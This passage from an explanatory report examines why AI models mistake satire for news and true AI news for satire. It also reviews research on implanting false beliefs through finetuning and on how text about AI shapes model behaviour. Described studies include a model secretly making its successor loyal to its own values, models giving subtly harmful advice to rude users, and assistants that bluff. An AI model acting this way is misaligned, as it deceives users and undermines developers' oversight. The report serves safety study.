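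Size alone was less useful. Llama 3 70B did slightly worse than the 8B version when sources conflicted, and all the models Schuster and colleagues tested, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, were susceptible to repetition. Naphade found that larger models tended to change their answers less in response to documents. That could protect them from satire, but it may also make them less responsive to true reports of recent events. Knowledge from training cannot replace search for such events. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, accuracy on American and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

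Systems also don't always use the strongest model to answer. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Walters and colleagues chose it because it was cheap to test. A company running a free search service has the same reason to use a small model and open few pages.

There is also a limit that no amount of intelligence removes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is satire depend on how common satire is and on how much more likely a satirist is than a reporter to produce that text:

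P(satire | text) / P(news | text) = [P(text | satire) / P(text | news)] × [P(satire) / P(news)]

Suppose that one in a hundred comparable texts is satire. If a satirist and a reporter would be equally likely to write the excerpt, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the model should still put the chance of satire at one in a hundred, however capable it is. The sentence about the label printer would make that ratio very large, because a reporter would almost never write it. A stronger model can make better use of small oddities, such as a company closing a paid service every Friday, but it cannot use the sentence about the label printer if the system has removed it.

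### What better reading can repair

A stronger model can reason more carefully about the excerpt, and it can also open the page, look up the publisher or search for an announcement by the company. Which of these it needs to do depends on where the sign of satire is.

| Where the sign is | What could recover it |
|---|---|
| In the text the model already holds | More careful reading, with the source's reliability in mind |
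| Further down a page the model has not opened | Opening the page and reading to the end |
| On the page, but removed by the extractor | Fetching a fuller version, or looking up the outlet |
| On the original page, when the search found a copy | Finding the original |
| Nowhere on the page | Checking the claim against independent sources |

There is good evidence that putting the full page in the prompt helps. In tests by Walters and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page among search results, but none when the page was in the prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16. In such failures, the page often raised the correct answer's standing in the model's internal calculations but didn't lower the outdated answer's standing enough. On another task, repeating the user's question and instructions after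 each opened page corrected 26% of failures.

Training can help a model weigh what it has read. Schuster and colleagues finetuned a small model to give the same answer whether or not text was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Prompting alone was usually not enough. These experiments did not use satire.

The later rows of the table depend on what the web contains. A search for the headline might lead from Workplace Software Digest to The Brackwater Herald, but only if a search engine has indexed the original and the copier has kept the wording. Larkmoor's website would show no announcement about Fridays, which is a reason for doubt, but companies don't announce everything, and a real leak wouldn't appear there either. A careful model that found nothing more could tell the user that its only source was a software site and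 that it could not confirm the story. The user would then have reason to doubt the claim but still wouldn't know it was a joke.

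## Do models also mistake true news about AI for satire?

A system that doubts every surprising story will also doubt true ones. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A model that called this report a joke would make a false dismissal, the opposite of the error in the Osbert example. Chatbots have dismissed true news before, as when ChatGPT denied a military raid that had taken place hours earlier. No study appears to have measured how often this happens with news about AI, but there are good reasons to expect that it does.

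### True stories that sound invented

Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that it also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. By December some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had said that anyone not using the new term was "the enemy". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes an explanation from Trump that a satirist could have used unchanged: "It's not artificial, it's super."

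In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would force military contractors to cut ties with the company. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that this penalty is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The dispute centred on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that on 4 March the company received a letter confirming the designation.

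Silicon Babylon's satirical article *Pentagon Declares AI Company 'Too Helpful' for National Security* covers the same event. In it, Claude annoys the military by sending it links to mindfulness podcasts and a coupon for organic kale. The coupon is invented, but the Pentagon really did penalise Anthropic. A model that dismissed the whole article as fiction would be wrong about its central fact.

The third example is a mathematics paper that Anthropic released on 2 December 2026, which solves the invariant subspace problem and is credited to an internal Claude model. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of that space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), reported that the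 proof had passed a machine check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an independent audit, then rebuilt the formal proof and ran it successfully through three proof checkers. The audit's page has a section for children, and a reader who judged the publisher by its name might well take it for a comedy site.

All three events happened after January 2026, the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8. Any news can fall after a cutoff, but AI news is harder to judge for two other reasons. A developer cannot train a model on coverage of that model's own release or of later rivals, so the names of current products will often be unfamiliar to it. The news may also contradict what the model learned. Its training data would describe the invariant subspace problem as unsolved, probably in many places, so a report that a chatbot had solved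 it in five pages would conflict with that data.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

The best-documented false dismissal concerns a political event. Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am New York time, WIRED asked the free versions of four AI products why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Like the question about Osbert, this question presupposed that the event had happened, but this time the premise was true.

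WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that ChatGPT, when asked about these events, answered, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise. Claude first wrote that it had no information about such an event, which "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", but then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources.

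Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT could not have learned about the raid in training. WIRED gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude and Gemini and September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT. The important difference was that Claude and Gemini looked for current information. Perplexity failed because its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model, a spokesman said. The company did not explain that classification, but the question's apparent implausibility may have contributed to it.

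WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows down answers, so companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need it. They don't disclose how these systems work. The article calls it "a product defect" when a company advertises live search but its chatbot doesn't search to answer a plain question about current events.

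The Tow Center's argument is more convincing, since two products with old training data got the answer right on the first morning. But its own test is weak evidence because it only repeated one question two days later, when far more coverage was available and OpenAI may have changed its search settings. The test shows that the training cutoff did not prevent a correct answer, but it is less useful for estimating how often ChatGPT would choose wrongly.

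Some suspicion of reports about the raid was reasonable that week because, as PolitiFact found, AI-generated images were circulating, including one of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. A system had to accept that the raid happened while rejecting some of the pictures.

False dismissals can also make users distrust accurate reporting. Perplexity told its user that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The Tow Center warns that confident answers of this kind may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. The raid was also partly AI news, because Axios reports that the US military used Anthropic's models in it. A chatbot that denied the raid would probably have rejected that report too.

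### Gemini and the "alternate reality"

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. Karpathy wrote that it suspected him of deceiving it or "playing some elaborate joke on it", as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

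Gemini had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date and apologised once it had access to live information. Its own search changed its answer after articles supplied by a user had not. This makes some sense, since a user can forge an article more easily than a whole set of search results. But people who want to know whether a story is real often paste it into the chat, and Gemini failed in that situation.

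The closest known case involving AI news is in a forum post from February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). Its writer asked Gemini 3.0 Pro which language models were at the frontier and then read its displayed reasoning. The search results mentioned GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, but the reasoning described them as "speculative" models and the search results as "fictional projections". When the writer asked who led the Department of War, the reasoning included this comment on the news reports Gemini had found: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." Gemini still correctly named Pete Hegseth.

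According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the false dismissals were mostly in its reasoning and not in what users read. In one case, Gemini concluded in its reasoning that the search results were probably a test scenario and planned to answer as if they were true. This way of reaching the right answer is fragile, because a slightly different prompt might lead the model to add a disclaimer or leave out the "fictional" products. The examples come from one user who had noticed the problem and looked for more cases, so they don't show how common it was. Several newer models have also since overtaken the one in the examples.

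There seems to be no well-documented public case of a model telling a user that a true report about its own maker was satire. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would be a good test for a Claude model whose training data ends before the dispute, particularly with search turned off.

### Distrust of a whole kind of news

Models can also label true news as fake when it predates their training cutoff. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested whether models make this mistake more often with celebrity stories than with other real reports. The test used 1,421 real articles about celebrities and private life, and 379 real hard-news articles on subjects such as politics and crime. All came from GossipCop, part of a public collection of news labelled real or fake. Each model classified the articles as real or fake from their text, without search results or information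 about the source.

GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled 20.9% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful difference between the two kinds of article, so the bias is avoidable.

The gossipy tone of celebrity news does not seem to explain on its own why models call it fake. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the style of hard news while keeping their claims. The share that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%, and DeepSeek's share stayed at 10%. Lai also examined the reasons the two models gave in 85 errors. In about a third, the reason was that claims about someone's private life are impossible to verify. In about a quarter, it was that entertainment journalism in general is unreliable. Another third fitted neither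 pattern.

Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 errors, with no detectable loss in its ability to catch fake articles. For GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected only 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

The collection dates from 2020 or earlier, well before these models' cutoffs, so outdated training data cannot explain most of the errors. Models might similarly distrust AI news, because many reports rest on a company's account of its own unreleased product, which outsiders can't verify. But Lai did not test AI news, and the models could only label stories real or fake, not satire.

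Lai also reran the same prompt on the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake. DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of them, which is a reason to be cautious about a screenshot of a single answer.

### How much implausibility is worth

A strange event is more likely to be satire than an ordinary one, but the strength of this evidence depends on what the reader knows. Bayes' rule, which the previous section applied to a single excerpt, shows how much this can matter. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that one in a hundred stories about AI is satire, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. A report on the Super Intelligence order has a jokey style that is five times as likely in satire as in news. Two models then judge its content:

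| | Model with old training data | Up-to-date model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of satire | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| How much likelier the style is in satire | 5 times | 5 times |
| How much likelier the content is in satire | 50 times | 2 times |
| Resulting odds of satire | 250 to 99 | 10 to 99 |
| Probability of satire | About 72% | About 9% |

Both models reason correctly from the information they have, but the one with older information still dismisses a true report. The up-to-date model treats the content as weaker evidence of satire because it has learned about recent events. Stanciuc's page title begins "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology", which presents the order as the latest of several renamings. Another renaming is less surprising to a model that has learned about the earlier ones.

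The calculation multiplies the ratios for style and content, which is valid only if the two are independent within satire and within news, and they probably aren't. Reporters often write playfully about odd events, and Giella's article opens with "It's a bird! It's a plane! It's superintelligence!" Once a model has accounted for the odd content, the playful style is weaker evidence of satire. If that style only doubled the odds of satire, the first model's estimate would fall from 72% to about 50%.

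Classifiers have mistaken true stories for satire or fake news. *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020) lists "bizarre but true" stories as one cause of the errors it sampled from an older satire detector. The detector also labelled a Politico report as satire, possibly because it took literally the headline's claim that a politician "bursts" into contention for vice president. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a language model labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it judged the injury "highly improbable".

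Implausibility is a particularly weak cue for satire in AI news because satirists exaggerate what AI companies and governments do, and the real events of 2026 often went further than a model with older training data would expect. In November, shortly before the invariant subspace paper appeared in December, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). A reader who had followed such announcements would find the invariant subspace paper impressive but not absurd.

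### More suspicion or more checking

Developers could respond to the false acceptances in the earlier sections by telling a model to be more suspicious. With the same invented prior, 10,000 stories would include 100 satirical ones and 9,900 true ones. If the instruction raised the share of true stories mistaken for satire from 1% to 5%, the model would wrongly reject another 396 true stories, nearly four times the total number of satirical ones. A test that counted only false acceptances would still show an improvement.

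Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found a similar trade-off. They asked models to rate how believable claims about events after October 2023 were, from 1 to 7. That date was the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o-mini, the main model they tested. Some prompts first described persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. These descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its average rating of false ones.

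The effect reversed when the prompt included a short reminder that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. Gemini then rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had without any briefing, and the gap between the two averages grew from 0.88 to 1.96 points. GPT-4o-mini had already improved with only the list of tactics, and the reminder helped it further. A similar prompt for satire might describe its usual signs and add that true news about AI can also be absurd, though nobody seems to have tried this. The experiment used AI-generated falsehoods instead of satire, and the models rated the claims while simulating American adults.

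Better evidence about the event helps more reliably. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,392 claims based on news events from November 2025 and asked whether each was real, fake or ambiguous. GPT-5.1 matched the final verdict on 51.9% of the claims when it had only material published at least three days before the event, and on 81.0% when it had material from up to three days afterwards. Xu and colleagues warn that a verdict given before the event tends to reflect a model's existing biases and how plausible the claim sounds.

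The models were also scored on whether they recognised that the early evidence was insufficient. On this measure, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims, so always giving that answer would have scored 84%. GPT-5.2 scored 80.7%, GPT-5.1 68.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 23.7%. The weaker models often declared a claim real or fake before there was enough evidence to tell.

Checking can correct both errors because the result can raise or lower the probability that a story is satire. Suppose, again for illustration, that a search finds independent confirmation for 90% of true reports and 5% of satirical ones. If the model with old training data finds confirmation of the Super Intelligence order, its estimated probability that the report is satire falls from 72% to about 12%. If it finds none, the probability rises to about 96%. The confirmation has to be independent because a careless check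 would count copies of a satirical story as confirmation.

By the same numbers, one true report in ten would fail the check and look almost certainly satirical. That share would be higher in the first minutes after an event, or for an announcement by a small AI company that few reporters cover. Claude found ten sources on the morning of Maduro's capture, but a minor product launch may have only the company's own page for days. In such cases, it is better for a model to say that it can't confirm the report yet than to say that the event didn't happen.

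## What do models learn when satire about AI is in their training data?

The errors in the previous sections happened while a model was answering a question. Satire about AI can also affect a model earlier, when a developer trains it on web pages that include satirical articles. The NewsBiscuit story about Uberdork illustrates two risks. A model trained on it could later repeat as fact the false claim that developers make chatbots err on purpose. The model could also learn from Gerard, the app that bluffs at the limit of its knowledge, that AI assistants generally bluff, and then bluff more often itself.

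The studies described here trained models on invented news, short stories and commentary, not on satire about AI, so their results apply to satire only by analogy. Most also finetuned an existing model, whereas satire on the web would mostly reach a model in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training.

### False stories with a warning attached

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested whether finetuning can teach a model that a story is false. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They then took the same steps for each claim:

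1. They had a language model write about 10,000 varied documents that treated the claim as true. The ones about Sheeran include Reddit threads debating whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility.
2. They added several sentences before and after each document to warn that it was fabricated. One warning called the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".
3. They finetuned a copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on these documents.
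4. They asked the finetuned copy 50 questions about the claim. Some were open questions, some had a gap to fill, and some checked that the model was doing more than parroting the documents.

A model's belief rate is the share of questions it answers as if the claim were true. The term describes only the model's answers. The table gives the average belief rate over the six claims.

| What the model had read | Average belief rate |
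|---|---|
| None of the documents | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings, in finetuning | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings, in finetuning | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in context | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim left belief at a similar level. The model could interpret the warnings, because it rejected most of the claims when it read the same documents in context. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same effect.

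Mayne and colleagues also tried four other kinds of label on the smaller Qwen model, including presenting the claim as fiction, attributing it to an unreliable source and giving it a 3% chance of being true. The average belief rate rose from 12.0% before finetuning to more than 97% with every kind of label.

The fiction label is the closest of these to a satire tag. Satirical pages usually have much less obvious signals than the warnings in this experiment. If pretraining works like this kind of finetuning, keeping "Satire" tags in the training text would probably help little.

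### Denials that worked

The wording and position of a denial greatly affected belief in the claim. When the warnings also said what had really happened, such as that Noah Lyles had won the race, average belief fell to 39.9%. Belief remained highest for the more plausible claims.

The researchers then wrote new documents that treated two of the claims as myths and denied each one within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". After finetuning, belief was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, was a dentist. In response to open-ended questions, the model said Holloway was not a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank, apparently because it had learned to associate the name with the word. Belief dropped to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry.

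A satirical article never contains a denial of this kind, but other people's writing about it might. The sentence "The Brackwater Herald joked that Larkmoor would switch off Osbert on Fridays" marks the claim as a joke while stating it, so it may work as well as a direct denial. None of these studies tested such a sentence. A fact check that repeats the false story and then explains what happened is more like the documents with corrections, which still left models with a fair amount of belief in the false claims.

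A small informal test by another researcher suggested that attributing a document to a well-known fiction author reduces a model's belief in it far more than calling it false. However, the test used only one claim, and the researcher later said that differences in phrasing explained most of the effect.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Finetuning on documents makes a model better at predicting their words. In principle, a model could learn to predict the documents about Sheeran while still answering that he never won the race. Mayne and colleagues tested whether finetuning can produce such a model, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

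They first finetuned the smaller Qwen model on documents with repeated warnings, along with 150 questions about the eruption and answers that did not accept it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as one finetuned without those answers, and it continued to deny the eruption in conversation. When the researchers then removed the questions and continued finetuning on the documents alone, the belief rate rose quickly, even though the model could already predict the documents without accepting the claim.

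They conclude that finetuning biases models towards representing the claims as true. A model can learn to treat them as false, but that solution is unstable unless something in the training data keeps it in place. They call this explanation partial because they do not know where the bias comes from.

A short follow-up experiment put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model only to produce the document that came after it. This prevented any increase in the model's belief in the claim, presumably because the model could take the claim from the paragraph instead of storing it as knowledge.

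### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A false belief would do less harm if the model dropped it as soon as a user objected. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using 24 false facts. For each one, they finetuned a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

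The finetuned models used the false facts in tasks that did not mention them. For example, the researchers tested the cake fact by asking for smart-oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles lowered belief only slightly. In four-turn debates with another model, the finetuned models often defended the false facts, citing supporting details from the documents. Making a model reason for longer had little effect, and larger models held the facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

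The same model was much easier to talk out of false facts supplied in a prompt. It used them in its answers but often gave them up in the debates. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) reports that training models to accept facts listed in their prompts made such beliefs stronger than prompting alone did, but the beliefs still did not withstand push-back over several turns. A user may therefore be able to correct a joke from a search result fairly easily, whereas a model that had learned the joke in training might defend it in every conversation.

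Plausibility strongly affected how well false claims could be implanted. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were brittle. Invented events from around or after the model's knowledge cutoff were the easiest to implant. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers looked for a pattern in the internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. This worked for most of the falsehoods, but for none of the events after the cutoff.

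Disclaimers reduced belief only in the most blatant falsehoods. Even a note calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did not reduce belief in more plausible ones. Telling the model to pretend the claims were true prevented belief only when the training text was formatted as a chat.

Much satire about AI mixes absurd and plausible claims. In the Larkmoor item, Osbert's holiday with a label printer contradicts what any model has learned about chatbots. But the Friday closure is the kind of recent event that Slocum and colleagues found easy to implant. A model trained on many copies of the item might therefore learn the closure as fact but not the holiday.

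The best reason to doubt that this would happen often is that, in these experiments, a model typically came to believe a fact only after reading between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about it. Few satirical articles are repeated that often. However, many satirists make similar jokes about AI, for example that chatbots are plotting against their users. A model is probably more likely to pick up a recurring idea like this than the details of one invented event.

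### Changing the training instead of the text

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tried to teach a model that documents are fictional without adding a warning to them. Finetuning normally works by calculating changes to the model's internal values, called gradients, that help it predict the text better. Penman's method, Goggles, uses a set of small networks to alter the gradients before they reach the model, so that the model learns both what a document says and that the document is fictional.

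Penman used a second copy of the model as a teacher to train the networks. The teacher's prompt contained the document and an explanation that it was fictional, so the teacher could answer questions about it correctly. The networks learned to adjust the gradients so that a model finetuned on the document without that explanation would give similar answers. Training took about 190 hours of computing on advanced AI chips. Penman could then use the networks on new documents without retraining them.

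The tests used two claims from *Negation Neglect* and two new sets of invented subjects. The table shows how often the finetuned models treated the invented content as false.

| Invented subject | Warnings in the text | Goggles, no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 94% |
| Holloway the dentist | 0% | 76% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 89% |
| 50 subjects from different fields | 12% | 94% |

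Overall, models flagged the content as fictional about 9% of the time after finetuning with warnings and about 91% of the time with Goggles. Changes in their scores on two general tests were within measurement noise.

Another version of Goggles taught models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as test material. The models mentioned this origin mostly when a question was about whether the content was real, and never in answer to neutral questions in the final stage of the runs. Models might therefore be able to learn that a story is a joke from a satirical site, which would be more informative than learning only that it is fiction.

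Penman tested Goggles only on a model with 8 billion parameters and only with LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves the model's original values unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Goggles also failed to apply the fictional frame when finetuning made smaller adjustments at each step than it had been trained for. Training the model directly on a teacher's answers about each subject did as well as Goggles on the two claims where Penman tried it. But that method needs new questions and answers for every subject, which would be impractical for thousands of satirical articles.

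A developer would also have to decide which documents should pass through Goggles. The classifiers described earlier sometimes mistake satire for reporting and reporting for satire. If one of them labelled a true report as satire, the model would learn that a real event was fictional and would wrongly dismiss it in any conversation where it came up.

### Why models know that Harry Potter is fiction

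Readers of *Negation Neglect* objected that training can't always make models treat text as true. Pretraining data contains a vast amount of fiction, yet models correctly identify Harry Potter as a fictional character.

One proposed explanation is that pretraining mixes novels with encyclopaedia entries, reviews and news, so a model that treated a novel's events as true everywhere would predict the other texts badly. It therefore has to learn which claims belong to which setting. Finetuning on 10,000 documents about Sheeran's victory puts much less pressure on the model to learn this distinction.

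The researchers replied that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. A model could have learned from those descriptions that the character is fictional, without learning anything from a label on the novels. This fits their finding that a denial can keep a model from believing a claim when both are in the same sentence. They also recalled an experiment in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, belief was close to zero.

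A familiar fictional setting may also help a model recognize a claim as fiction. The team finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that supposedly destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often recalled the event but dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Ed Sheeran doesn't win an Olympic sprint in any well-known film, so the model had no similar story to connect that claim with.

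Retracted scientific papers could be a more natural test, because publishers often leave the text online and add a notice at the top. In rough early trials, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings but described the paper as retracted when they asked about it directly. They did not treat this as firm evidence, since the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction.

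The objection is convincing for famous novels but weaker for satirical news. Many web pages describe The Onion as a satirical site, so a model can easily learn that. Far fewer discuss any particular Onion story, so a model could still learn the story's claims as fact if its training data included enough unlabelled copies.

The main experiments used LoRA and taught one claim at a time. Nobody has shown whether the effect persists when a developer pretrains a large model on documents that carry warnings and cover many different claims. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this and got mixed or negative results. They suspect that models have seen too few documents with warnings to learn how to use them, so a larger trial might give different results.

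### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model might not need a warning if it had learned to absorb less from unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found some evidence that models can learn this. They gave historical figures made-up aliases and finetuned a model on statements linking each alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. One source always gave the right name and the other always gave a wrong one. The model could work out which source was reliable from separate questions and answers about the aliases.

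The researchers then finetuned the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions that would show which were right. The model learned more from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. On one test, however, the model learned even more from a source it had never seen before, and the researchers could not explain why.

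Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect with more ordinary signs of credibility. When they revised their documents to cite real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none, the level of belief hardly changed. The two results are compatible because the random strings had been perfectly reliable signs of the truth earlier in the finetuning, while an institution's name in a web page is much less reliable.

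The web address could be a more useful clue, since it names the site. Adding addresses to training text can also reduce the amount of data a model needs, as noted in the first section. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also reports that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched one trained without them on 100 billion. In that study, labels for a document's quality or topic had no noticeable benefit. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* found that topic labels written by a model worked about as well as addresses.

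The studies also differ on which part of the address matters. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, performance dropped significantly when the model received only the part after the site's name. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that both parts contributed. The site's name usually reflected a document's format and quality, while the rest usually reflected its topic. For satire, the site's name would be the important part, because the rest of the NewsBiscuit address would look much like a news article's.

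All of this research measured how efficiently models learn in general, not whether they become less likely to repeat claims from unreliable sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* suggests, only as a hypothesis, that a model may learn to prioritise useful sources. It also raises the possibility that web addresses help a model organise its training text without indicating the text's quality.

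Recognising poor sources could help a model store much more useful knowledge. In a controlled experiment, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that a model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of its training text was junk. Satire makes up far too little of the web to have such an effect by itself. But if web addresses helped a model discount junk, they might also help it discount satirical sites. A developer could test this by asking the model about claims that appear only on those sites.

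### Stories about AI as a guide to behaviour

Text about AI could influence how a model acts as well as what it states. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from such text how AI systems are expected to behave. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on nearly the same data, changing only the material about AI. They then gave the models situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one situation, the model was designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' goals.

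The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The researchers wrote training documents about the situations in the main questions but not those in the other questions. The last column gives results for the main questions after further training to make the models helpful and safe, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Material about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Other questions | Main questions after further training |
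|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training data. Those about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to the other questions and lasted through further training. Those about harmful AI had a modest effect, and only on the main questions. After further training, the model given these documents chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

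That reassuring result depended on when the documents appeared in training. When the researchers added documents about harmful AI only near the end of pretraining, the models chose the harmful action 67% to 74% of the time. After further training, the figure was still 42% or 43%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding such documents late could therefore do lasting harm, at least in models this small and on questions with two possible answers.

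The fall from 45% to 31% after most material about AI was removed is weak evidence about the effect of satire, because the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which would have included research, news and science fiction along with any satire. Ordinary text about AI may make models behave worse, but this experiment doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good behaviour through fiction, with much less success. One set of stories added a loyal AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The researchers suspect this was because the stories contained too much plot and scenery, and because the more effective documents were closer to the test questions. Satirical news items are short and often entirely about what an AI system did, so their form is closer to those documents than to a novel. The weak results for fiction are therefore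 only slight evidence that satire would have little influence.

Finetuning on stories has changed a model's behaviour in other experiments. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insulted a helpful character, who then began to give subtly harmful advice. The finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model finetuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with rude users.

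Every training example began with a user asking for a story, but this explicit fictional setting didn't prevent the behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversations. Warnings have failed in a similar way. Mayne and colleagues finetuned a Qwen model on examples of harmful answers, each with a warning that the model should not respond like this. The model adopted the behaviour about as often as one trained without the warnings. This didn't happen with every model they tested.

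*Story Imprinting* also concludes that a model takes on more from characters who resemble it. In one experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. The finetuned model picked up the helpful characters' habit. The researchers found the same pattern across many experiments.

If the same is true of satire, Gerard could have more influence than a robot that plots to destroy humanity because, apart from his bluffing, he resembles the assistant that developers want. NewsBiscuit ridicules his bluffing, and a human reader understands that as criticism. A model might learn to bluff without learning the criticism, as some models did with the warnings. However, the characters in those stories were all human, and the model read about the same kind of behaviour at least 100 times in a small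 set of examples.

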